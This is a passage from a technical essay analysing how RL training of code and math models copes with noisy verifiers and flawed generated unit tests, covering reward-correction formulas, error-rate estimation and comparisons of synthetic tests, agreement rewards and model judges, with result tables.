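average of wG = −J × (contribution of wrong programs) = J × (contribution of correct programs)

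Correct programs contribute the gradient that a perfect verifier would produce. The average update points in the same direction and is J times as long.

The uncorrected reward has the same property. The forward weight is the observed reward r minus a constant, 1 − FNR, and a constant multiplied by G averages to zero. Any other constant would give the same average update, so finding its direction does not require knowing the FNR. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix but note that the constant affects individual updates in small batches, particularly when training uses clipping.

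If all eight programs in a group fail, ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, but the forward correction gives each a weight of −0.7, which makes all eight less likely. If all eight pass, each gets a weight of +0.3. Cai and colleagues describe the forward correction as the more stable of the two corrections because it avoids dividing by J. But it can itself add variation on hard tasks. If 5 percent of programs pass and the FNR is 20 percent, the average squared weight is 0.61, compared with 0.05 when the algorithm subtracts the average reward instead.

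### Why standard GRPO cancels both corrections

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels any constant that a correction adds to the rewards and any positive factor it multiplies them by. For example, in a group of eight samples with two passes, the backward correction above gives rewards of 1.6 for the passes and −0.4 for the fails. Their average is 0.1 and their standard deviation is 0.866, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. The original rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages, and so do the forward weights.

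Both teams therefore had to change how GRPO computes advantages. Cai and colleagues apply the corrected values directly. Their backward version subtracts the average value of the other programs in the group and divides by a fixed or slowly changing number. Their forward version subtracts nothing by default.

The corrected runs differ from the uncorrected GRPO runs both in using the error rates and in not dividing by the group's standard deviation. That division magnifies the effect of a lone mistaken pass, so removing it could help even without the error-rate correction.

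### Estimating the false negative rate during training

Rule-based mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so Cai and colleagues focus on the false negative rate (FNR). To estimate it, they have TinyV, a small verifier model that Xu and colleagues trained to find false negatives, recheck each rejected answer with a 10 percent chance at every training step. The training software multiplies the number of rejections TinyV overturns by ten to estimate the total number of false negatives.

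For example, suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,024 answers and rejects 624. About 62 of the rejected answers go to TinyV, which classifies 10 as correct. The software then estimates 100 false negatives in total, so the FNR is 100/(100 + 400) = 20 percent. To smooth out chance variation, the software gives this new estimate a weight of 0.1 and the previous running estimate a weight of 0.9.

The method assumes that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV is always right. The reported counts give reason to doubt the second assumption. In one run, 9.3 percent of all answers were rejected by the checker and sent to TinyV, which overturned 27 percent of those rejections. If each rejected answer had a 10 percent chance of being sent, the checker rejected about 93 percent of all answers. If TinyV was also always right, the checker's FNR was close to 78 percent, far above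 the 10.4 percent measured for a rule-based checker on MATH-500. Either the answers in training were unusually hard to check or TinyV accepted many wrong ones.

Cai and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for one pass through a mathematics dataset. The table gives the average percentage of problems they solved on six benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rules only | Rules and appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
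|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the rule-based reward by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When the models had eight attempts per problem, it did better for only two of the four models. Appeals without the correction restored credit to some correct answers but lowered accuracy for three models. The benefit therefore seems to come from how the forward correction weights answers, and it is unclear whether the estimated false negative rate contributes.

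A test with wrong error-rate estimates supports the same conclusion. The team injected errors with an FPR of 10 percent and an FNR of 20 percent, then gave the forward correction FNR values between 10 and 30 percent. Accuracy hardly changed. The backward correction also worked when the estimates were too low, but it performed worse when they were too high, because the estimated J in the denominator became too small.

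The largest gains came from an experiment where the errors depended on the format of the answer. The false positive rate was 20 percent, and the false negative rate was 5 percent for some formats and 45 percent for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 31.2 percent with the backward correction and 31.9 percent with the forward one. The uncorrected run ended at 17.6 percent, below the model's 20.3 percent before this training.

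J was at least 0.35 for every format in that experiment, so the theory of random errors predicts slower learning but no decline. In another uncorrected noisy run, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the training, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 percent, while both corrections kept it at about 74. These declines suggest that the uncorrected runs were unstable, and dropping the division by the standard deviation may have been enough to stabilize them. A run that dropped the division without using any error rates would show whether the rates matter.

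### Correcting the variance as well

El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward correction and apply it to both Dr. GRPO and GRPO. With Dr. GRPO, they subtract the group's average corrected reward and stop there. For GRPO, they also want to divide by the standard deviation that the clean rewards would have had, which they cannot observe. They estimate its square as

Z = V − r̄ × FNR(1 − FNR)/J² − (1 − r̄) × FPR(1 − FPR)/J²

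Here V is the variance of the corrected rewards in the group, and r̄ is their average, which estimates the share of correct programs. The two subtracted terms are the variance that the errors add. If the policy solves a task 25 percent of the time, the FPR is 20 percent and the FNR is 30 percent, the expected result is 0.8775 − 0.21 − 0.48 = 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75, the variance of the rewards without errors.

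The variance estimate Z is unreliable in small groups, and the team used groups of five. At the same error rates, a group with four passes has V = 0.8 and r̄ = 1.2, which gives Z = −0.08. A variance cannot be negative, so the algorithm replaces such values with a small positive number. Dividing by the square root of that number makes the advantages very large. If the number were 0.01, the failing program's advantage would be −16.

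The complete algorithm has two stages:

1. Set aside 20 percent of the training data. Turn half of the correct answers into wrong ones by changing numbers or inserting bugs, then run the verifier on everything. The share of wrong answers that it accepts is the estimated FPR, and the share of correct answers that it rejects is the estimated FNR.
2. Train on the remaining data. For each prompt, sample five answers, convert the verifier's scores to 0 or 1, apply the correction, compute the advantages and update the policy. The objective includes a KL penalty but no clipping.

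The calibration set has to be large if J is small. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the estimate of J is within a fraction δ of the true value, with probability at least 1 − η, if the set contains at least this many correct answers and as many wrong ones:

m = 2 ln(4/η) / (δ²J²)

Keeping the error to at most 10 percent with 95 percent confidence requires an m of about 3,500 at J = 0.5 and about 88,000 at J = 0.1. The GSM8K calibration set had 747 answers of each kind, which guarantees an estimate of J to within 0.108, or an error of up to 18 percent for one of the two reward models used and 24 percent for the other. These are worst-case bounds, and the usual sampling error would be less than half as large.

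Sampling error is probably a smaller problem than the choice of wrong answers. The FPR depends on which mistakes the policy makes, and a bug inserted into a finished solution may be easier or harder to detect than one the policy writes. Measuring the FNR on reference solutions would be misleading for generated unit tests. If a developer keeps only tests that the reference solution passes, the measured FNR is zero, even if the tests reject many other correct programs.

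### Results on mathematics and code

El Mansouri and colleagues first injected random errors into the rewards at known rates. This table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training with Dr. GRPO. Without injected errors, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.33 percent and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.69 percent.

| FPR, FNR | 1/J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
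| 5%, 15% | 1.25 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 10%, 20% | 1.43 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 20%, 30% | 2.00 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 30%, 40% | 3.33 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 40%, 50% | 10.0 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

The corrected run did better in every comparison. At error rates of 20 and 30 percent, the correction recovered 4.66 of the 8.41 points that Qwen had lost. On MATH, at rates of 10 and 20 percent, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 39.49 to 45.16, which is less than half of the way to the 52.24 reached with clean training.

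The team then replaced the injected errors with those of two reward models, language models trained to score answers. One had an FPR of 22 percent and an FNR of 32 percent, and the other had an FPR of 2 percent and an FNR of 39 percent. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 2.3 points for Qwen and 4.5 and 6.7 points for Llama.

The code experiments used APPS, a collection of programming problems, and the reward again came from a reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. The reward model accepted 53 percent of wrong programs and rejected 23 percent of correct ones, so J was about 0.24. The correction raised the share of test problems solved from 9.01 to 10.50 percent for Qwen3-0.6B and from 8.55 to 8.68 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. On the 3,765 test problems, that is about 56 and 5 more problems solved. If the calibration set was 20 percent of the 4,450 training problems, the bound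 allows an error of almost 60 percent in J.

All of these runs used the same random seed, so they do not show how much results vary by chance. The GRPO experiments with Qwen3-0.6B include a version that corrects the rewards and then divides by the corrected rewards' standard deviation. This is mathematically the same as not correcting them, so the difference between that version's results and the uncorrected version's gives a rough indication of chance variation.

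| Source of errors | Uncorrected | Rewards corrected | Rewards and variance corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected, FPR 20%, FNR 10% | 75.73 | 75.44 | 77.88 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 76.47 | 72.82 | 79.12 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37 | 73.13 | 75.18 |

The first two columns should be equal, but with the first reward model they differ by 3.65 points. El Mansouri and colleagues interpret that drop as confirmation that the correction needs both parts. Under their cancellation argument, however, there should be no drop, so chance or some other difference between the runs must have caused it. The gains in the last column are all positive, but at 2.2 to 2.8 points they are smaller than that unexplained difference.

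### A larger step or a weaker penalty

With Dr. GRPO and one pair of rates for all tasks, the correction simply divides every advantage by J, because the FPR cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group average. In a group of eight with two passes and J = 0.5, the advantages change from +0.75 and −0.25 to +1.5 and −0.5. A developer could get the same objective, apart from its overall scale, by keeping the noisy rewards and multiplying the KL coefficient by J, which here would reduce it from 0.01 to 0.005.

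With a basic optimizer, the larger scale would also act like a higher learning rate. But El Mansouri and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so doubling all the gradients barely changes the steps. The main remaining effect is the weaker KL penalty, and according to the earlier formulas for the end point, a penalty this small should make little difference.

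Qwen's results on GSM8K fit a rescaling fairly well. Its accuracy gain grows steadily with 1/J, from 0.7 points when 1/J is 1.25 to 8.0 points when it is 10. Llama's results do not fit, because its gain is larger when 1/J is 1.25 (10.4 points) than when it is 10 (3.6 points).

Three of the corrected Llama runs also beat clean training, by 2.8 to 5.4 points. Neither a higher learning rate nor a weaker penalty explains this, because the corrected runs have the same average update and penalty as the clean run, with more random variation. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization, which keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely. If the noise itself had that effect, the uncorrected runs should have benefited too, but they did worse than the clean one. An unusually poor clean run is a simpler explanation, and repeating the runs with other seeds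 would test it.

A shorter experiment with Llama-3.2-1B shows how the correction interacts with clipping. It lasted 50 steps, less than half a pass through the data.

| FPR, FNR | No clipping, uncorrected | No clipping, corrected | Standard clipping, uncorrected | Standard clipping, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 51.30 | 58.01 | 56.95 | 60.95 |
| 20%, 30% | 47.04 | 52.78 | 53.79 | 58.81 |
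| 30%, 40% | 41.77 | 47.40 | 48.52 | 56.18 |

Restoring standard clipping helped the noisy runs about as much as the correction did, and it doesn't require knowing the error rates. Using both worked best. With much tighter clipping, the correction added about a point or less at the two lower noise levels and lowered performance by 1.2 points at the highest. This would be expected if the correction helps by letting the policy move further in each step, since tight clipping prevents that. The KL penalty has little influence so early in training, which also supports this explanation, but AdamW should have canceled most of the increase in step size, which counts against it.

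The comparison lacks two controls, an uncorrected run with the KL coefficient multiplied by J and an uncorrected run with a higher learning rate. If either matched the corrected run, a developer could skip the calibration set and tune those two settings as usual.

Knowing the error rates would be essential if J were negative, because dividing by J would then reverse every advantage and make the update favor correct programs again. Both teams assume that J is positive, and neither tested the negative case.

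### Errors that average rates cannot repair

A single false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are averages over many tasks and programs. If the errors are concentrated in certain tasks, the corrected rewards can be wrong on every task even though their average is right. Suppose faulty tests reject every program on 40 percent of tasks, and the tests for the rest are perfect. The FPR is 0 and the FNR is 40 percent, so the corrected reward is 1/0.6 = 1.67 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Correct programs now get 1.67 instead of 1 on the sound tasks, but they still get 0 on the broken tasks, so the policy still learns nothing from those.

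The correction can strengthen a harmful update. The suite with the wrong leap-year test can have a J of −1. If J is 0.8 across the dataset, the correction multiplies that task's advantages by 1.25, and the model learns the mistake faster.

Errors tied to particular programs cause a similar problem within a task. Suppose the tests always miss one bug, which occurs in a fifth of the wrong programs, and catch all others, so the FPR is 20 percent. Suppose they also reject correct programs at random, with an FNR of 30 percent. The backward correction gives wrong programs an average reward of 0, as intended. But programs with the missed bug get 1.6 every time, while correct programs average 1. Training therefore still favors the bug over correct code, as it did before the correction, when the average rewards were 1 and 0.7. As the bug spreads, the FPR also rises above the value that the developer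 measured.

Cai and colleagues express this as a covariance. They assume in their proof that, among equally correct programs, the verdict is unrelated to G, the direction that makes a program more likely. If the verifier more often passes programs with a certain style or bug, the two are related, and the covariance between them remains in the update as a bias. When superficial features predict the verdict, Cai and colleagues recommend combining the correction with a stronger verifier.

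Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with their answer key, which was wrong for half of the questions. The correction did no better than plain GRPO and stayed more than 3 points below clean training on MATH-500, even though, as Gupta and Joshi note, it had the true noise rates. Four other modifications of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, also failed to close the gap.

The format-dependent errors that the correction seemed to overcome were milder than those in Zhu and Kang's experiment, where a correct answer to an affected question could never pass. Both kinds of error recurred whenever the model gave the same answer to the same question, but the format-dependent errors left correct answers more likely to pass than wrong ones in every format.

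### Rates for individual tasks and the gap for unit tests

The obvious refinement is to estimate separate error rates for each task. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows this, but they use one global pair of rates in every experiment and leave finer estimates to future work. Cai and colleagues also suggest modeling reliability for individual cases as a next step.

Task-level rates could in principle repair even the leap-year example. When the FPR and FNR are both 100 percent, the backward correction gives a reward of 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail, which reverses the faulty verdicts. But a developer who knows this much about the test could correct the test itself. If a faulty test rejects every program, J is 0 for that task and the formula is undefined.

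Between these extremes, dividing by each task's J would increase advantages most for the tasks with the least reliable tests. A task with a J of 0.2 would have its advantages multiplied by 5, and errors in estimating J would matter most for such tasks. Averaged over many updates, this would give every task the weight it has under clean rewards, but it would also add a lot of random variation. Giving tasks with unreliable tests less weight, or dropping them, may work better in a run of ordinary length.

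No experiment has shown whether either correction helps when the reward comes from running unit tests. Cai and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and El Mansouri and colleagues used tests on APPS only to estimate error rates and measure final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi's survey lists trials on injected random errors, format errors and reward models, but none on test suites. Rewards equal to the fraction of tests passed would need a different formula. For the single-cell flips that Plesner and colleagues injected with probability p, the corrected reward would be (r − p)/(1 − 2p), where r is the observed fraction, but standard GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction too. The stepwise reward that Zhang and colleagues used with generated tests needs no estimate of how often the tests are faulty.

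A developer could estimate a task's false positive rate with an audit like Zhang's on MBPP, but the audit would also identify which programs the original tests wrongly accept. Adding tests that reject those programs would change their rewards directly, which no correction based on average rates can do.

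## When flawed synthetic tests are better than none

A developer who doesn't use generated tests can leave the model as it is, train only on tasks that have trusted tests, or get the reward from another source, such as a model judge or agreement among the model's own programs. Flawed generated tests may work better than some of these alternatives but not others. Most teams also removed many bad tests before training, so a good result with filtered tests is weak evidence that unfiltered tests would work.

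### Compared with no training

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on tests written by a language model. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 124,006 programming questions in a standard form and generated about 20 tests for each. Many of the expected outputs were wrong, so the team had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct write one program per question and discarded every test that program failed. They then dropped questions with fewer than five tests left. This filtering removed about 39 percent of the tests and 30 percent of the questions.

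The training runs used the hardest quarter of the remaining questions and rewarded a program only if it passed every test. The table shows the average score across nine benchmarks and the score on one of them, LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Average, untrained | Average, trained | LiveCodeBench, untrained | LiveCodeBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 50.9 | 29.0 | 30.1 |
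| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 52.3 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.9 | 34.2 | 34.9 |

All three averages rose, so training with the filtered tests was better than no training. Two thirds of the large gain in the second row comes from HumanEval and HumanEval+, where the instruction-tuned version of the same model already scored 91.5 and 86.0, and the LiveCodeBench score did not improve. The base model may mostly have learned to answer in the expected form. No run used trusted tests, so the experiment can't show how much the remaining test errors reduced the gains.

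In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues report that synthetic tests did not help when they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on KodCode, a synthetic collection of problems and tests.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 84.1 | 71.7 | 57.2 |
| 10,000 random problems | 16.4 | 82.1 | 71.7 | 56.7 |
| 10,000 problems, without easy or thinly tested ones | 17.5 | 83.6 | 72.1 | 57.7 |
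| The filtered problems with new tests | 19.4 | 84.8 | 72.3 | 58.8 |

Training on the random sample left the model's average score half a point lower than before training. The whole drop comes from HumanEval+, where the model solved about three fewer of the 164 problems, so the training looks more ineffective than harmful. Rewards rose quickly toward 1, so few groups had any differences in reward for the model to learn from.

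Ye and colleagues blame false positives for this. But easy problems would produce the same reward curve, and the filter removed those as well as problems with few tests. Ye and colleagues also write that training on the filtered problems left the model below its untrained score, but in their table it scores half a point higher. The last row is better evidence that the tests mattered, because new tests for the filtered problems raised the score by 1.1 points.

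### Compared with a dataset's own tests

Two teams each trained one copy of a model on a dataset's original tests and another on synthetic ones. Ye and colleagues used TACO, a collection of competition problems, about 40 percent of which had five tests or fewer. For each problem, a language model wrote one program to generate inputs and another to check them against the problem's limits. A reference solution supplied the expected outputs, and the team kept about 20 tests per problem that exposed errors in a deliberately varied set of wrong programs.

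Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, also had a language model write input generators. They kept an input only if two solutions known to be correct gave the same output, then dropped every problem that the untrained model never solved. They trained each copy of the model with DAPO on 3,000 problems with 16 tests each.

The first row below gives LiveCodeBench scores from Fu and colleagues. The others give the three-benchmark average from Ye and colleagues.

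| Model | Untrained | Original tests | Synthetic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

(For Qwen2.5-7B with synthetic tests, the published average is 56.7, but the three scores behind it average 53.9.)

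Synthetic tests did better in every row, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. The problems differed slightly between the two arms, because Fu and colleagues filtered each set with its own tests and Ye and colleagues lost some problems for which they could not generate tests. Zhang and colleagues, who developed RobustTests, found similar-sized gains, with test generation and test selection each adding about 1.5 percent on LiveCodeBench.

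In both comparisons, only the inputs were synthetic. The expected outputs came from running trusted solutions, which rules out most of the errors that make correct code fail. The results therefore support generating more inputs for a task that someone has already solved. They do not apply to a new task where a language model also has to work out the expected outputs.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer to that situation in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. Their test writer, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, produces both the input and the expected output from the task description alone. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these tests for 150 steps and another copy on ground-truth tests. They describe the two copies' improvements over the untrained model as comparable, both in writing programs and in writing tests, but give no scores in the text.

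The test writer had learned from trusted tests through a method called CURE, which rewarded it for writing tests that accept programs that pass the trusted tests and reject programs that fail them. This training raised the share of its tests that were correct from 43.6 to 72.2 percent on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The experiment suggests that a developer can use trusted tests on some tasks to train a test writer, then use that writer's tests to train another model. It does not show that tests from a model without such training would work as well.

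### How mostly wrong tests can still rank programs

Wang and colleagues also derive a condition under which faulty tests favor correct code. Let a be the share of generated tests that are correct, b the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and c the chance that it passes a wrong test. Assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. On a randomly chosen test, the correct program then beats the wrong one with probability a(1 − b) and loses to it with probability (1 − a)c. The difference is

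μ = a(1 − b) − (1 − a)c

This equals J for a single generated test. If the reward counts how many tests a program passes, adding tests makes it increasingly certain that the correct program scores higher when μ is positive, and that the wrong one does when μ is negative.

For tests from a 14-billion-parameter model trained with CURE, b was 36.5 percent and c was 9.1 percent. At those rates, μ is positive whenever more than about 13 percent of the tests are correct. Wrong tests do little harm because most of them reject both programs.

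Whether flawed tests are useful depends on the reward rule. If 72.2 percent of tests are correct, a correct program passes all 16 tests in a set only 0.5 percent of the time, so a rule that requires passing every test would almost never reward it.

The condition also assumes that tests err independently and that all wrong programs are equally likely to pass them. A program based on the same misunderstanding as the tests will pass far more of the wrong tests. On the benchmark LiveBench, untrained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote correct tests 27.8 percent of the time. At that accuracy, with b unchanged, μ becomes negative for any program that passes more than 24 percent of the wrong tests.

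### Compared with agreement or a judge

A developer can train a model without expected outputs by rewarding programs that agree with one another. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model write inputs for each problem, ran a group of its programs on them, and scored each program by how often its output matched the most common one. They trained on LiveCodeBench's problem statements and measured accuracy on the same problems. In a comparison run, they used the benchmark's public tests, which are reliable but incomplete.

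| Reward and algorithm | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | Qwen3-4B, pass@16 | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.0 | 34.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |
| Public tests, GRPO | 33.8 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 37.1 |
| Agreement, GRPO | 27.8 | 30.9 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| Agreement, ERPO | 36.7 | 46.3 | 35.1 | 50.9 |

With the same algorithm, rewarding programs for passing a few trusted tests worked much better than rewarding them for agreeing with the majority. Rewarding agreement raised pass@1 by less than 2 points and lowered pass@16 by 3.5 and 5.5 points. Programs that agreed with the majority on every input were still wrong 44 percent of the time for the smaller model and 52 percent for the larger one, so the reward often strengthened a shared mistake. Disagreement was a more reliable sign, since programs that matched the majority on half of the inputs or fewer were wrong more than 91 percent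 of the time.

The team's algorithm, ERPO, uses this asymmetry. It ignores the half of each group with the highest agreement, penalizes low-scoring programs in the other half, and keeps the policy's choices from becoming too random. ERPO gave the best results in the table, but no run combined it with public tests, so the comparison does not show that agreement is a better reward than those tests. Part of the gain may come from a low starting point, since Fu and colleagues measured 54.1 percent for untrained Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode on one version of the benchmark.

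*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both agreement and generated tests to choose which programs to reward. One model writes the programs and the tests, and the software runs every program on every test. A selection rule picks a set of programs and tests that agree with one another, and the selected programs earn the reward. The model also earns a reward for tests that a selected program passes but slightly altered copies of it fail, which discourages tests that every program passes.

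Without any trusted tests, this method raised the programming score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct by 14.5 percent relative to the untrained model. The selection rule became less reliable as the model changed. Adjusting it with as few as ten labeled tasks increased the gain to 21.6 percent, which Fan and colleagues call competitive with training on ground truth.

The team also filtered the tasks before training, dropping those whose table of passes and failures contained too few independent patterns. This filter needs no labels and removes tasks the model would learn little from. But it can't distinguish a suite that passes correct programs and fails wrong ones from a suite that does the reverse, because both can produce the same number of patterns.

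A model judge is another substitute for real tests. In the MBPP experiments by Plesner and colleagues, a large judge came close to real tests, but a small one did much worse. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewards for diffusion models, which refine a whole program over several passes. Rewards that did not run the code, such as a static check or similarity to a known solution, often gave more stable training than rewards from running tests. The static check was more reliable on hard problems, probably because programs for them rarely pass any tests.

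Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, add noise by altering the wording of the prompts, and they run no tests. Half of the reward is similarity to a program with the most common structure, and the rest depends on format and repetition. Their gains therefore don't show whether training can tolerate faulty tests.

### A pool of 100 tasks

Suppose a developer generates tests for 100 tasks and uses an all-pass reward. For each task, a group of eight programs contains three correct ones, three with the same common mistake and two with other mistakes. The table shows four kinds of test suite and the advantages each produces under GRPO.

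| Suite | Tasks | J | Correct programs | Common mistake | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 1.0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Expects an output that no program gives | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses the common mistake | 12 | 0.4 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Expects the output of the common mistake | 8 | −0.6 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

The 60 sound tasks teach the policy to prefer correct code. The 20 tasks that no program can pass waste computation but do not change the policy. The 12 with a missing test help remove other mistakes but reward the common one as much as correct code. The last eight make the common mistake more likely and correct code less likely.

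Over the whole pool, the FPR is 12 percent, the FNR is 28 percent and J is 0.60. A pool with 52 sound tasks, 28 silent ones, 20 with a missing test and none that mislead would have the same rates. If the same errors occurred at random on every task, each task would have a J of 0.60, and all 100 would train the model toward correct code, though more slowly. A positive average J therefore does not show whether the pool is worth training on.

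How the misleading tasks relate to the others matters more. In this example, a sound task and a misleading task that involve the same mistake push training equally hard in opposite directions. If all eight misleading tasks concern leap years but only five of the sound ones do, training will tend to spread the leap-year mistake, even while the model improves on most other subjects. A broad benchmark could easily miss this.

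Filtering can raise the average while also increasing the share of misleading tasks. If the developer drops every task on which no program passes, the 20 silent tasks disappear and J rises from 0.60 to 0.75. All eight misleading tasks remain, so their share of the pool grows from 8 to 10 percent.

The filter that Zeng and colleagues used instead discards individual tests that a stronger model's program fails. If that program is correct, the filter removes the tests with wrong expected outputs and leaves a sound suite, unless a test was already missing. If the program contains the common mistake, the filter removes the test that would have caught it. Suppose the stronger model makes the common mistake on a tenth of the tasks of each kind. The pool then has about 79 sound tasks, 20 with a missing test and one that misleads. The filter has removed nearly all the false negatives but left more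 suites that accept the common mistake. More misleading tasks would survive if unclear instructions had confused both the test writer and the stronger model.

Real test suites contain similar mixtures. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes tests generated for tasks that already had solutions labeled correct or incorrect. On one task, the new tests rejected many wrong programs that had been passing and almost no correct ones. On two others, they caught wrong programs but also required correct code to handle inputs outside the stated limits. On a fourth, the share of supposedly correct solutions that passed fell by 7.33 percentage points, and manual inspection showed that the test was valid and the rejected solutions had bugs. Automatically deleting every test that rejects a "correct" solution would have removed this valid test.

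Whether to add flawed tasks to trusted ones is a harder decision than whether to train at all. Suppose the developer already trusts 30 of the 60 sound suites. Using the whole pool adds 30 more sound tasks, but also 20 silent ones, 12 with a missing test and eight that mislead. A developer with only 30 trusted tasks may need the extra variety, while one with thousands may gain little from it. In Nvidia's experiments, which started from thousands of filtered problems, adding faulty ones did harm. None of the studies here varies the number of trusted tasks while keeping the flawed ones the same, which would show when the added tasks start to do more harm than good. A developer who has stricter tests for the flawed tasks could use an audit like Zhang's to find many of the suites that accept a common mistake.
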